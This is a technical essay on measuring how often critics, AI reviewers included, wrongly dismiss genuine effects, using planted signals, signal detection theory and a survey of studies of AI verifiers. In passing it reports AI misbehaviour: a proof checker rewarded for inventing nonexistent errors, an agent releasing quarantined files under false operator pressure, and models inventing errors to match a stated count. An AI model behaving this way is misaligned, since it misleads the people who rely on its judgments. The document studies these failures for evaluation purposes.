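Abadie and colleagues added simulated bursts to their data in software, about 100 seconds apart, and fitted a curve to the results for each kind of burst. They summarised each curve by the strengths at which the search found 50% and 90% of the signals. For one common test signal at 235 hertz, these were 5.6 and 26.8, in units of $10^{-22}$ per square root of a hertz. A burst had to be almost five times as strong to have a 90% chance of detection as to have a 50% chance, at least partly because the simulated waves came from random directions and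 the detectors respond poorly to some of them.

In the same units, the Equinox event had a strength of 10. For test signals at 100 hertz, close to the frequency at which the search registered the event, the 50% point was 9.2 for the algorithm that found it and 14.1 for the one that missed it. The comparison is rough because the planted signal had a different shape and was strongest at 58 hertz, but it suggests that the organisers chose a strength that gave roughly an even chance of detection, so it isn't surprising that the two algorithms disagreed.

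ADMX's 95% detection rate applies to signals of a single strength, not to weaker ones. Bartram and colleagues gave all 1,773 of their software signals the power predicted by one of the two standard axion models, a sensible choice because they wanted to know whether they could rule out that model. For an earlier run, described in *Axion Dark Matter eXperiment: Run 1A Analysis Details* (2023), Boutan, LaRoque and colleagues used 25,000 software signals with a wide range of strengths, but they used them to estimate the uncertainty in the measured power rather than a detection rate.

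The physicists also found from the 1,773 signals that their analysis underestimated signal strength. When it removed the smooth background from the data, it also removed part of each signal, so the measured power averaged 82% of the power they had injected. They corrected their later measurements for this. Organisers who test a critic should likewise record each signal's strength in the data the critic receives, rather than the strength they intended.

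These efficiencies describe search programs, but organisers can fit a similar curve to a critic's dismissals. A convenient one is

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{1 + (x/x_{50})^b},$$

where $x$ is the strength, $x_{50}$ is the strength at which the critic dismisses half of the signals, and $b$ determines how quickly dismissals fall as signals get stronger. The organisers should plot the verdicts before fitting it. A critic who considers very strong signals too good to be true would dismiss many at both ends, and this curve would hide that.

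### Reweighting the planted signals

To get a single false dismissal rate from the curve, the organisers need to know how common genuine effects of each strength are. Suppose they plant 40 signals at each of three strengths, with the following results.

| Strength | Planted | Dismissed | Rate | Assumed share of genuine effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40 | 2 | 5% | 10% |
| Moderate | 40 | 10 | 25% | 30% |
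| Faint | 40 | 24 | 60% | 60% |

The critic dismissed 36 of 120 signals, so the raw rate is 30%. But this treats the three strengths as equally common. If most genuine effects are faint, as in the last column, each rate should count in proportion to its share $w_i$:

$$D = \sum_i w_i d_i = 0.1(0.05) + 0.3(0.25) + 0.6(0.60) = 0.44.$$

The critic would lose 44% of genuine effects, almost half as many again as the raw rate suggests.

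LIGO's physicists have to weight their simulated signals because they simulate far more nearby sources than would occur in nature. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2010), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence*, gave each simulated signal a weight equal to the cube of its distance, then divided the total weight of the signals found by the total weight of all of them. A signal from twice as far away therefore counted eight times as much. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), a study of the population of merging black holes and neutron stars, also reweights its simulated signals, but the set is much larger, with about 1.2 million passing the detection threshold in the most recent runs.

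Reweighting has a cost, because a few heavily weighted signals can dominate the result. The effective number of signals is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2},$$

where $w_j$ is now the weight of each individual signal. In the example, 120 signals are worth about 87, and the 95% interval around the 44% runs from roughly 34% to 54%. *GWTC-4.0* (2025), which uses gravitational waves to measure the expansion of the universe, requires the effective number of simulated signals to be more than four times the number of real events. Organisers who expect most genuine effects to be faint can reduce the loss by planting more faint signals in the first place.

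A more serious difficulty is that the organisers may not know what share of genuine effects falls at each strength. Estimating the shares from effects that critics have already accepted would underestimate the false dismissal rate, because critics have dismissed many of the faint ones. In the example, 60% of genuine effects are faint, but only 43% of accepted ones are, so using the accepted effects as weights would give a rate of 37% instead of 44%. The organisers can correct for this by dividing the number of accepted effects at each strength by the critic's acceptance rate for that strength, but not if the critic accepts almost none of the faint ones.

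LIGO can partly rely on geometry to estimate the mix of strong and faint signals, since there is more space at greater distances. A field that investigates miscellaneous anomalies has no similar basis for an estimate. If 60% of its genuine effects were strong, 30% moderate and 10% faint, the same critic would have a false dismissal rate of only 16.5%. I would be reluctant to trust any single overall rate, because it depends on a guess about this mix, while the rates for each strength do not.

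Organisers should publish the strength of every planted signal and the critics' verdict on it, so that readers can apply their own weights. *Compact Binary Coalescence Sensitivity Estimates with Injection Campaigns* (2025) describes a public release of this kind, with details of each simulated signal that LIGO's searches detected.

### Sensitivity and threshold

The organisers calculate the false acceptance rate from planted artifacts in the same way, with the same intervals. Together, the two rates show whether a critic is good at telling genuine effects from artifacts or merely tends to give one answer, such as accepting everything.

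Signal detection theory separates these two qualities. It assumes that each anomaly leaves the critic with an overall impression of how genuine it looks, which the theory treats as a score. Genuine effects get higher scores on average, but the two groups overlap. The critic accepts every anomaly whose score is above some threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations. If $H$ is the share of genuine effects that the critic accepts and $F$ is the share of artifacts it accepts, then

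$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(84\%) \approx 1$. The threshold $c$ is zero for a critic who makes both errors equally often, positive for one who leans towards dismissal and negative for one who leans towards acceptance.

Two critics can have the same false dismissal rate and differ greatly in ability:

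| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| False dismissal rate | 20% | 20% |
| False acceptance rate | 5% | 40% |
| Sensitivity $d'$ | 2.49 | 1.09 |
| Threshold $c$ | 0.40 | −0.29 |

Critic A is too strict for some purposes, but setting its threshold to zero would easily fix that. It would then dismiss only 11% of genuine effects and accept 11% of artifacts. Changing the threshold would not fix Critic B, because it would have to dismiss 71% of genuine effects to get its false acceptance rate down to 5%. An organiser who measured only false dismissals would consider the two critics equally good.

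Instructions seem to change an AI model's threshold more easily than its sensitivity. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports this pattern after applying these formulas to models that should refuse unsafe requests and answer safe ones. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether an AI had written a text. When the researchers raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, the threshold moved towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, while sensitivity stayed about the same. In the other 24, the model gave the same answer to nearly every text under both conditions. Because the false dismissal rate depends on the instructions as well as the model, organisers who change the instructions need to measure it again.

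If a critic accepts all of the planted signals or none of the artifacts, $z$ is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, so that 50 out of 50 becomes 50.5 out of 51.

The other limit is that the formulas assume scores for genuine effects and artifacts are equally spread out. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on factual questions in 168,000 trials and found unequal spreads in all three, with a ratio of narrower to wider spread between 0.52 and 0.84. At a ratio of 0.6, a critic of constant ability could appear to have a $d'$ of 1.6 at a lenient threshold and 2.0 at a strict one. Organisers can avoid this by asking critics how confident they are that each anomaly is genuine, then calculating the probability that a random planted signal gets a higher confidence than a random planted artifact. This is the measure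 $A$ from the fidelity check, used here for a different purpose, and it does not depend on any one threshold.

#### Choosing a threshold and comparing critics

Finn's rule was to fix the tolerable rate of false alarms and then minimise false dismissals. Adams, Meacher and colleagues (2013), in *Gravitational-Wave Detection using Multivariate Analysis*, describe a search program that does this automatically. It tries many thresholds and keeps those that recover half of the simulated signals at the lowest signal strength while letting through no more than, say, 1% of noise. The program uses one half of the simulated signals to choose the thresholds and the other half to measure performance. Organisers who adjust a critic need to split their planted signals in the same way, because a threshold chosen on one set partly fits the chance features of that set.

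Comparing two critics is much easier if both judge the same planted signals. LIGO's search programs all analyse the same simulated signals, according to the detection catalogue *GWTC-5.0* (2026). Suppose one critic dismisses 10 of 50 signals and another dismisses 18 of 50. If they judged different signals, two equally good critics would differ this much by chance about 7% of the time. If they judged the same signals, and the second critic dismissed the same 10 plus 8 more, all 8 disagreements went in one direction, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time between equally good critics.

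### Bounds for unresolved verdicts

So far the critic has always accepted or dismissed. When some verdicts are unresolved, the organisers can calculate the rate twice, counting those verdicts first as dismissals and then as acceptances. With $u$ unresolved verdicts, the false dismissal rate lies between

$$\frac{k}{n} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{k+u}{n}.$$

The hypothetical critic in the first section dismissed 6 of 20 genuine effects and left 3 unresolved, so its false dismissal rate on these cases is between 30% and 45%, depending on how the unresolved verdicts are counted. This range doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 20 cases. Taking the bottom of the Wilson interval for 6 of 20 and the top of the interval for 9 of 20 widens the range to between 15% and 66%.

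The bounds would be wide for a critic who often asks for more data, but they prevent the critic from hiding dismissals by labeling them unresolved. Which bound is closer to the truth depends on whether somebody collects the extra data, because an unresolved anomaly that nobody follows up is lost just as a dismissed one is.

The same critic accepted 4 of 80 artifacts and left 6 unresolved. Counting all unresolved verdicts as dismissals gives a sensitivity of 1.77 and a threshold of 0.76. Counting them as acceptances gives 1.67 and 0.31. The sensitivity hardly changes, as expected if "unresolved" means a score between the other two verdicts. If it had changed a lot, the critic would probably have been leaving cases unresolved for some other reason, such as their length or subject.

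### How a good record hides lost effects

Planted signals measure the share of genuine effects that a critic dismisses. People who check a critic's work more often ask what share of its dismissals were wrong, but that share can be low even when the critic dismisses many genuine effects.

Suppose a critic receives 10,000 claims, of which 2% are genuine. It dismisses 20% of the genuine effects and 95% of the artifacts.

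| | Accepted | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine effects | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Artifacts | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 9,350 dismissed claims are genuine, so more than 99.5% of the critic's dismissals are correct. That share is high mostly because genuine effects are rare, and the critic still dismissed a fifth of them.

The accepted claims look much worse, since 490 of the 650 are artifacts. Anyone who followed them up would find that about three-quarters were wrong and would probably ask for a stricter critic. A stricter threshold would let through fewer artifacts, but it would also wrongly dismiss more than the current 40 real effects, and nobody sees those errors.

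Re-examining a sample of dismissed claims would be a poor substitute for planting signals. Only one in every 234 dismissals is a genuine effect, so an auditor who thoroughly reinvestigated 100 of them would have about a 65% chance of finding none.

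## How often AI critics reject sound work

Researchers can measure AI critics more easily than human ones, because a model will judge thousands of cases with known answers. Most published tests use mathematics or computer code, where researchers can check a proof or run a program. Rejecting a valid proof is the same kind of mistake as dismissing a genuine effect, so a critic's false dismissal rate is the share of sound work it rejects. In studies from 2025 and 2026, this rate ranges from under 2% to more than 60%.

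An early example is CriticGPT, an AI code critic that OpenAI described in 2024. People inserted bugs into programs to train and test it, and the researchers counted both the bugs it caught and the problems it reported that did not exist. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) cites this work for the finding that longer critiques can contain more nonexistent defects.

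### Answers, proofs and programs

The simplest critics are short programs that mark answers to mathematics problems. Developers use them to train language models, which get a reward whenever the program accepts an answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared the verdicts of three such programs with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers. The programs rejected 14% of the correct answers on average. They work by fixed rules, so they can fail to treat "180 minutes" and "3 hours" as the same answer. They rejected a larger share of correct answers when the answers came from stronger models.

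Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided the need for labels by rewriting correct answers in ways that cannot change their meaning. Every rejection is therefore a mistake, as with a well-made planted signal. One program rejected nearly half of the rewritten answers. In the default version of the same software, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop at the end. Another program gave no verdict on 12.7% of the answers but accepted the rest. Xin sensibly counted the missing verdicts separately, because a program that crashes needs a different repair from one that gives wrong verdicts.

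Such mistakes slow training, though they look trivial. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of these errors, explains that in one common method the useful signal is multiplied by $1 - a - d$, where $a$ is the false acceptance rate and $d$ the false dismissal rate. If a program accepts no wrong answers but rejects 14% of right ones, 86% of the signal remains.

Judging a proof takes more than matching an answer. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean, a formal language for mathematics, to help check proofs written in ordinary language. The system marked 11 of 56 correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete, which is closer to an unresolved verdict than to a rejection. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, used 21 AI-written proofs that experts had judged to compare an ordinary request to GPT-5.4 with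 an agent that had to spell out and justify every step. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, used human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave models a description of what a program should do and either a correct or a buggy version of it, then asked whether the program met the description. Farrag repeated their experiment with newer models. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) ran a similar test on computer hardware designs and confirmed by simulation which ones worked.

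The table gives results for the plainest instructions in each study, along with Sun's step-by-step agent.

| Study | Cases | Critics | Sound work rejected | Flawed work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Zeng and colleagues | Answers from a set of 8,000 | 3 marking programs | 14% | Under 1% of accepted answers were wrong |
| Xin | Rewritten versions of 4,990 answers | 4 marking programs | 5–46% | 0–16% of answers off by one |
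| *LeanSide* | 137 proofs | 1 system | 20% | "Very low" |
| Sun | 11 valid, 10 invalid proofs | GPT-5.4 | 24% | 23% |
| Sun | The same proofs | Step-by-step agent | 27% | 0% |
| Huang, Tang and colleagues | 1,000 proofs | GPT-5-mini | 8% | 34% |
| Jin and Chen | 737 pairs of programs, many repeated | 5 models | 42% | 12% |
| Farrag | 424 correct, 612 buggy programs | 6 models | 11% | 1% |
| Mahmud | 114 correct, 114 faulty designs | 12 models | 2–59% | 0–26% |

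Some of these samples are small. Sun's agent rejected 3 of 11 valid proofs, for which the Wilson interval runs from 10% to 57%.

In Mahmud's study, the models differed much more in how often they rejected sound work than in how often they accepted flawed work. Eleven of the twelve accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of the correct ones and Claude Haiku 5.5 only 2%. GPT-4.1 was both stricter than Claude Haiku 5.5 and worse at telling correct designs from faulty ones, with a sensitivity $d'$ that works out to 1.9, compared with 3.9. Even with its threshold moved to zero, GPT-4.1 would reject about 17% of correct designs and accept about 17% of faulty ones.

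Asking the same model again helps little. Mahmud took the majority of five answers from each of three models and found no improvement, because the five answers were identical for more than 90% of the designs.

### When the answer key is wrong

Many dismissals that looked false in these tests were correct. Farrag found that one collection of programs in Jin and Chen's study came with tests that never ran. The study's verification procedure therefore passed every program that loaded, including 252 that were supposed to be buggy.

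Farrag then checked all the programs against stronger tests and kept 424 that seemed correct. When the six models were asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, 135 of these programs were rejected by at least one model. A closer examination found real defects, such as failing on very large numbers, in at least 77 of the 135, and no defect in 23. Most of the others were ambiguous. Correcting the labels lowered the false dismissal rate from 10.6% to 3.7% when the models were asked only for a verdict.

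The true figure may be slightly higher, because Farrag checked the programs that a model had rejected most carefully. If every model accepted a defective program, it could remain classified as correct, and the models would get credit for accepting it. Doctors overestimate a scan's accuracy for the same reason when they biopsy only the patients with abnormal scans.

Huang, Tang and colleagues found the same problem in graded proofs. They examined 20 proofs that graders had marked as correct but GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error in 9 of them and a minor error in another 9, and its objections to the other 2 were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a weaker model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Two critics can therefore have similar measured false dismissal rates even if most of the objections from one of them are valid.

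### Invented faults

Critics can also reject flawed work for a fault they invented, and an organiser who checks only verdicts will give them credit for it. Mahmud examined the reasons given for 1,309 correct rejections and found that 94% named the actual defect. The exceptions came mostly from models that also rejected a lot of sound work. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the flaw in only 41%.

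*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports that the developers of a mathematics model rewarded a proof checker for giving flawed proofs the same scores as experts did. They realised that the checker could earn the full reward while describing errors that did not exist, so they trained a second checker to judge whether the reported errors were real.

Mahmud found three recurring reasons why models rejected correct hardware designs. The models misapplied rules of the hardware language, objected to unusual but legal notation, or demanded features that the description did not require. Similarly, a reviewer of a scientific paper can always ask for one more control experiment.

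Fixing a fault that does not exist can ruin sound work. Farrag asked the models to repair the programs they rejected. Of the 121 repaired versions of programs with no known defect, 35 failed their tests or did not run.

### The effect of asking for faults

Instructions that direct a model's attention to faults usually make it reject more sound work, but by less than one might expect. In their longest prompt, Jin and Chen asked for a verdict and, if it was negative, an explanation and a corrected program. They did not suggest that the program was faulty, but false dismissals still rose from 42% to 61%, according to Farrag's averages of their results.

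Farrag's newer models had much lower rates of false dismissal, but the longer prompt again raised them by roughly half, from 10.6% to 16.0%, or from 3.7% to 5.9% with corrected labels. It changed 158 verdicts on correct programs from acceptance to rejection and only 22 from rejection to acceptance. The models caught hardly any more bugs, since they were already catching 99% of them. A developer might still prefer the longer prompt, because 93% of the repairs to buggy programs passed their tests.

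A stricter approach is to check a proof several times and reject it if any check finds a flaw. Huang, Tang and colleagues call this pessimistic verification. In their best version, the model reads the whole proof, then each half, then smaller pieces, for up to seven checks. GPT-5-mini's false dismissal rate rose from 8.3% to 15.0%, while its false acceptance rate fell from about 34% to 18%. If seven checks each made independent mistakes at the original rate, they would reject

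$$1 - (1 - 0.083)^7 \approx 45\%$$

of the correct proofs. The actual increase was much smaller, probably because a model tends to object to the same proofs each time. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid accepting bad proofs would find this a good trade.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) asks a model to search for errors because pointing to a specific error is easier than certifying that a whole solution is correct. The paper acknowledges that such a critic may reject valid solutions, and uses its findings only as evidence against a solution.

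In one test, however, Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find flaws or gaps in the 21 proofs, instead of asking whether they were correct, and it judged all 21 correctly. Sun suspects that the model had seen discussions of these proofs during training, since they are public, so the result is weak evidence that asking for flaws is harmless. It does show that such a request doesn't always make a model reject everything.

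A prompt's wording may matter less than the details it supplies. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages with three to seven language errors each. Telling the models that a passage had errors, instead of asking whether it did, clearly raised the number reported by only two of them, and by about 0.6 errors. But when Yang overstated the number of errors by two, the four GPT and Claude models nearly always reported exactly the overstated number. GPT-4o reported one valid error in a passage when asked neutrally, but when told that there were six, it repeated that error and invented five more. The stated number hardly affected the two Gemini models. All of the passages contained errors, so the experiment does not show how often such prompts would make a model report errors in a text that has none.

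Pressure after a verdict can also change it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes an agent that correctly kept two suspicious files in quarantine because nobody had confirmed that they were safe. The operator falsely claimed that the quarantine was the agent's mistake. The agent resisted at first, but released the files when the operator insisted. Similar pressure could presumably lead a critic to reject an anomaly it had correctly accepted.

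Mahmud found that asking for the reasons before the verdict reduced false dismissals. For the three models that benefited most, this change in order alone raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. Telling them to work through the design step by step did not help if they still had to give the verdict first. In 15 responses, a model gave one verdict and then reached the opposite one in its reasoning. A debunker agent whose instructions name the conclusion in advance may have a similar problem, because its reasoning also comes after the verdict.

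### Papers with inserted errors

Reviewing a scientific paper is closer to a debunker agent's task than reviewing code is, but tests of AI paper reviewers provide less evidence about false dismissal. In most of them, researchers insert errors into papers and count how many the reviewer finds. An inserted error is a planted artifact, so these tests measure false acceptance, and a reviewer that objected to every sentence would get a perfect score.

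Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested eleven AI systems, which each caught between 30 and 71 of them. One version of GPT-5.5 caught 66 but made 704 comments, or about 70 per paper. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were justified, because the original papers had faults of their own. Litvak says the test did not measure false positives, which would require experts to check every comment.

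The SPOT benchmark, described in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), contains 91 known errors in 83 real papers. It penalises unfounded objections by reporting the share of a model's objections that match a known error. But this measure also counts an objection to a real, unlisted error as a mistake, and the benchmark has no set of sound papers, so it can't measure how often a model wrongly rejects one.

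Models have since become much better at finding these errors. The best system in the original SPOT study found 21.1%. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single request to a model catches more than half of the errors in a subset of 26 mathematics and computer science papers. It suggests that a preprint server could have caught them by screening every submission this way. The server's operators would need to know how many sound papers such a screen would flag before adopting it.

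*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) uses the usual test of inserted errors and also checks whether the number of issues a system raises correlates with a paper's citations, awards and review scores. The second test is useful, but a well-received paper can still be wrong. Peters and Ceci had the same problem, since the published articles they used could also have been wrong.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints, and kept one unaltered copy of each. Their own AI reviewer, Skepthical, found 71% of the inserted errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning. A panel of AI models, helped by software that checked the calculations, then assessed the objections to the unaltered papers. It judged 2.8% of Skepthical's objections to be clearly false in astrophysics and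 4.0% in machine learning. The rate was below 10% for most of the other systems. The panel rejected far more of the objections to the mathematics, 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

The false-positive rates here are shares of objections, not of papers. When asked for a one-sentence review, GPT-5.5 raised 131 objections to the unaltered machine-learning papers, of which 12 were false. With detailed instructions, it raised 69, of which 9 were false. Its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13%, even though it made fewer false objections. It also found more of the inserted errors with the detailed instructions.

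The 9 false objections could all have concerned one paper or nine different ones, so between 7% and 60% of the 15 papers received at least one. The reviewers did not have to accept or reject anything, so it is unknown whether any of these objections would have led to a rejection. The unaltered papers had no inserted errors, but they weren't necessarily sound, and the panel upheld many of the objections to them.

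### Agents that test hypotheses

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) describes POPPER, an AI agent that designs and runs tests to try to falsify a scientific hypothesis. POPPER starts from the null hypothesis that there is no effect and validates the claim only if enough evidence accumulates against the null. This burden of proof is the reverse of a debunker agent's, even though the paper describes the tests as falsification.

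It measures this evidence with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The agent can multiply the e-values from successive tests. If each test is valid and the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. An agent that validates a claim only when the product reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of validating a false claim, however many tests it runs.

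POPPER's power is the share of true hypotheses that it validates. If every claim it fails to validate counts as dismissed, its false dismissal rate is 1 minus its power. In the experiments, power rose as the agent ran more tests, so fewer real effects were dismissed, while false acceptances stayed under control. Extra checks in pessimistic verification, by contrast, led GPT-5-mini to reject some correct proofs. POPPER combines the evidence from all of its tests, but pessimistic verification rejects a proof after a single objection, much as a debunker agent does if it stops at the first plausible artifact.

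### No blind injection test so far

Nobody appears to have published a blind injection test of an AI debunker of scientific anomalies. Zubeldia and colleagues come closest in subject because their reviewers judged real research, but they planted errors rather than effects. Fa and Culjak instructed an agent to find no effect in real data, but the true answer was unknown. Farrag and Mahmud measured both false rejections and false acceptances against known answers, but on short programs and designs.

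The code studies are good evidence that false dismissal depends heavily on the choice of model and somewhat on its instructions, but their rates probably do not apply to anomalies. Anyone can ask a critic who calls a program faulty for an input that makes it fail, but when a critic blames an anomaly on a loose cable or a contaminated sample, the data may neither support the explanation nor rule it out. Plausible objections to anomalies are easier to find and harder to refute, so a debunker agent could easily dismiss more than the 4% of sound work that Farrag's models rejected.

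A debunker agent might make up for this by investigating an anomaly instead of judging it from a description. In the one relevant test, Farrag showed the models what each program did on the examples in its description. False dismissals under the longest prompt fell only from 16.0% to 14.4%, and with corrected labels the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

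## A blind injection test for an AI debunker agent

Organisers could build most of a blind injection test for a debunker agent from methods that physicists and astronomers already use. Among tests of AI agents, the closest precedent is *HEP-Ex-Bench*, by Novák, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They had agents write programs that analyse particle collisions, for example to measure the mass of the Higgs boson. They froze each program and ran it on simulated datasets with hidden true values, some of which could contain no signal. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored on average 60% as high as the experts' analyses. But these agents were measuring signals, and did not have to decide whether somebody else's claim was an artifact.

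Astronomers have tested simple critics. NASA's Kepler telescope watched about 200,000 stars for the small, regular dips in brightness that occur when a planet crosses in front of its star. Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues (2017), in *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*, used a program called Robovetter to separate likely planets from artifacts, and tested it on planted planet signals and planted artifacts. For faint candidates with periods of 200 to 500 days around stars roughly like the Sun, Robovetter accepted 76.7% of the planted planet signals, a false dismissal rate of about 23%. Some of this loss was deliberate. According to *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020), the team had tuned Robovetter to keep noise out of the catalogue and used planted signals to measure how many planets this excluded. Kunimoto, Bryson and colleagues (2025), in *LEO-Vetter*,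 report a false dismissal rate of about 9% for a similar program on simulated data from Kepler's successor, TESS.

Both programs apply fixed rules and cannot recognise a test, so their tests did not need secrecy. A debunker agent can open files, remember earlier cases and guess what the organisers are doing, so its test also needs the kind of secrecy LIGO used. Nobody has tried the combination in the table below, and the last column lists the parts that are new proposals.

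| Step | Existing practice | New proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Define the verdict | Forensic laboratories record "inconclusive" separately | The agent names a cause and a test of that cause |
| Choose where to plant | LIGO and Kepler plant at several stages of the data | Choose the stage by what the agent can inspect |
| Build the cases | Kepler uses planted signals and planted artifacts | Pair each signal with an artifact that looks the same at first |
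| Seal the register | LIGO's envelope; cryptographic commitments | Hide it from the agent that reports anomalies too |
| Insert the cases | LIGO plants a few signals, possibly none | Choose the rate by what the agent remembers |
| Open, remove and score | LIGO reveals after the verdict; Kepler keeps separate tables | Score the reasons as well as the verdict |

This invented example uses CHEOPS, a small European space telescope that measures the brightness of one star at a time. One AI agent searches the telescope's data for anomalies, and a debunker agent judges what the first agent reports. The organisers secretly make a bright star appear to brighten and fade by 30 parts per million (ppm) every 6.3 hours during a three-day observation. The first agent finds the signal, and the debunker blames the telescope's temperature. Temperature does affect CHEOPS, and the figures for the size of that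 effect are real.

### What the agent has to submit

The organisers first define a dismissal in writing, because an agent can reject an anomaly without using the word "artifact". A sensible definition covers any answer that calls the anomaly an artifact or advises against further work on it. *InquiTree* (2026), which presents AI research agents with false results, also scores agents by their actions, crediting them with spotting a false result only if they immediately repeat the study. If the debunker agent asks for a particular further observation instead of dismissing the anomaly, its verdict counts as unresolved.

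The agent should also give the probability that the anomaly is genuine, name the most likely cause if it is not, and describe a test that would confirm that cause. In the example, it gives a 10% chance that the signal is genuine. It names the temperature of the telescope tube as the cause and predicts that the tube warms and cools every 6.3 hours. "Some instrumental effect" would be unacceptable because no measurement could refute it.

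An agent can reach the right verdict and still reason badly, as some of the AI reviewers of hardware designs did. In an experiment in *Position* (2026), researchers gave an AI agent a false claim about electrons, and the agent correctly rejected it based on the evidence. The agent then defended its choice of measurement with three claims that its own tables contradicted.

Novák and colleagues score measurements with a logarithmic rule, which organisers can adapt for probabilities. If the agent gives a probability $p$ that an anomaly is genuine, its penalty is

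$$-\ln p \ \text{ for a planted signal}, \qquad -\ln(1-p) \ \text{ for a planted artifact}.$$

The debunker agent's answer of 10% on the planted signal earns it a penalty of 2.3, while an answer of 50% would have earned 0.7. On average, an agent gets the lowest penalty by stating the probability it actually believes. This holds only if the test includes artifacts, since an agent shown only planted signals would do best by always answering 100%.

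The proportion of genuine claims in the test also affects the agent's score. An agent that has learned from experience that one claim in fifty is genuine will do badly on a test where half are, even if it reads the evidence perfectly. The organisers can reweight the penalties to match a realistic proportion, or check whether planted signals get higher probabilities than planted artifacts.

### Where to plant the signal

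The organisers can plant a signal in the raw data, the processed data or a written claim. For CHEOPS, the raw data are images of the star. Software adds up the light inside a circle around the star in each image to produce the processed data, a series of brightness measurements.

Changing the processed data is easiest, but an agent with access to the images could detect the fake. If the organisers altered only the measurements from the standard circle, the signal would be missing from the images and from measurements made with other circles, and an agent that noticed this would be right to reject the signal. Even if the agent didn't check the images or other circles, the test could not show whether the processing would have weakened or removed a genuine signal.

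If the organisers instead brighten and dim the star in every image, the signal passes through all the later software. Kepler's astronomers planted most of their test signals in the image pixels, and also ran studies with signals added to the finished brightness measurements. Both kinds of study need considerable time and computing, according to *Detection of Potential Transit Signals in 17 Quarters of Kepler Data* (2016). Planting signals in the images still leaves the optics and the detector untested, because nobody can make a distant star vary the way LIGO could push a mirror. If the reporting agent fails to find the signal, the organisers count a miss and learn nothing about the debunker agent.

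A written claim takes the least work to prepare. The organisers write a short report of an anomaly, with a few figures, and ask the agent for a verdict. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tests AI auditors in a similar way, with corrupted claims from AI-written research reports, but it also gives them the research files so that they can check each claim. Without such files, the test measures how the agent reacts to a description, not whether it would have investigated the anomaly properly. Written claims are good for a trial run, but the main test should use the earliest data the agent can open, which in the CHEOPS example means the images.

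### Building signals and matching artifacts

The organisers make planted signals of several strengths and kinds, enough to reach the desired precision, and check their fidelity before using any. For CHEOPS, they might plant variations of 15, 30 and 60 ppm, along with single dips and slow changes.

*Detection of Potential Transit Signals in 17 Quarters of Kepler Data* reports that Kepler's astronomers used known objects for a quick check of their search software. Testing a debunker agent on known objects could also save effort, but they would be a poor substitute for planted signals. The agent may remember a famous star from its training, and every known object is one that earlier critics accepted.

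To get artifacts, Thompson and colleagues inverted Kepler's brightness measurements. This turns a planet's dip into a bump, which the search ignores, while much of the noise still produces dips. They also rearranged the years of data so that the dips from real planets no longer repeated regularly. Neither method is perfect. For example, some kinds of noise look different when inverted. They also had to remove stars with known planets or eclipsing companions. *Exoplanet transit search at the detection limit* (2026) inverts real data before planting its signals, so that nobody can mistake a real planet for a planted one.

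Inversion would not help in the CHEOPS example, because a smooth rise and fall looks the same upside down. The organisers would have to pick stars that earlier observations had shown to be steady. Otherwise, they might add a fake signal to a star that already varies.

The most useful artifact for testing a debunker agent is one that resembles the planted signal until somebody runs the right check. In the example, the organisers make a second case with the same 30 ppm variation every 6.3 hours, but caused by temperature. The temperature record rises and falls in step with the variation, and the brightness responds to temperature as it would in the real telescope. An agent that always blames temperature correctly rejects the artifact but also dismisses the real signal, while an agent that accepts everything mistakes the artifact for a signal. Only an agent that looks at the temperature record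 can reliably get both cases right.

### The sealed register

For each planted case, the register lists the exact data added, the time, the strength and the correct verdict. It should also include the result each likely check would give, because the organisers need it to score the agent's reasons.

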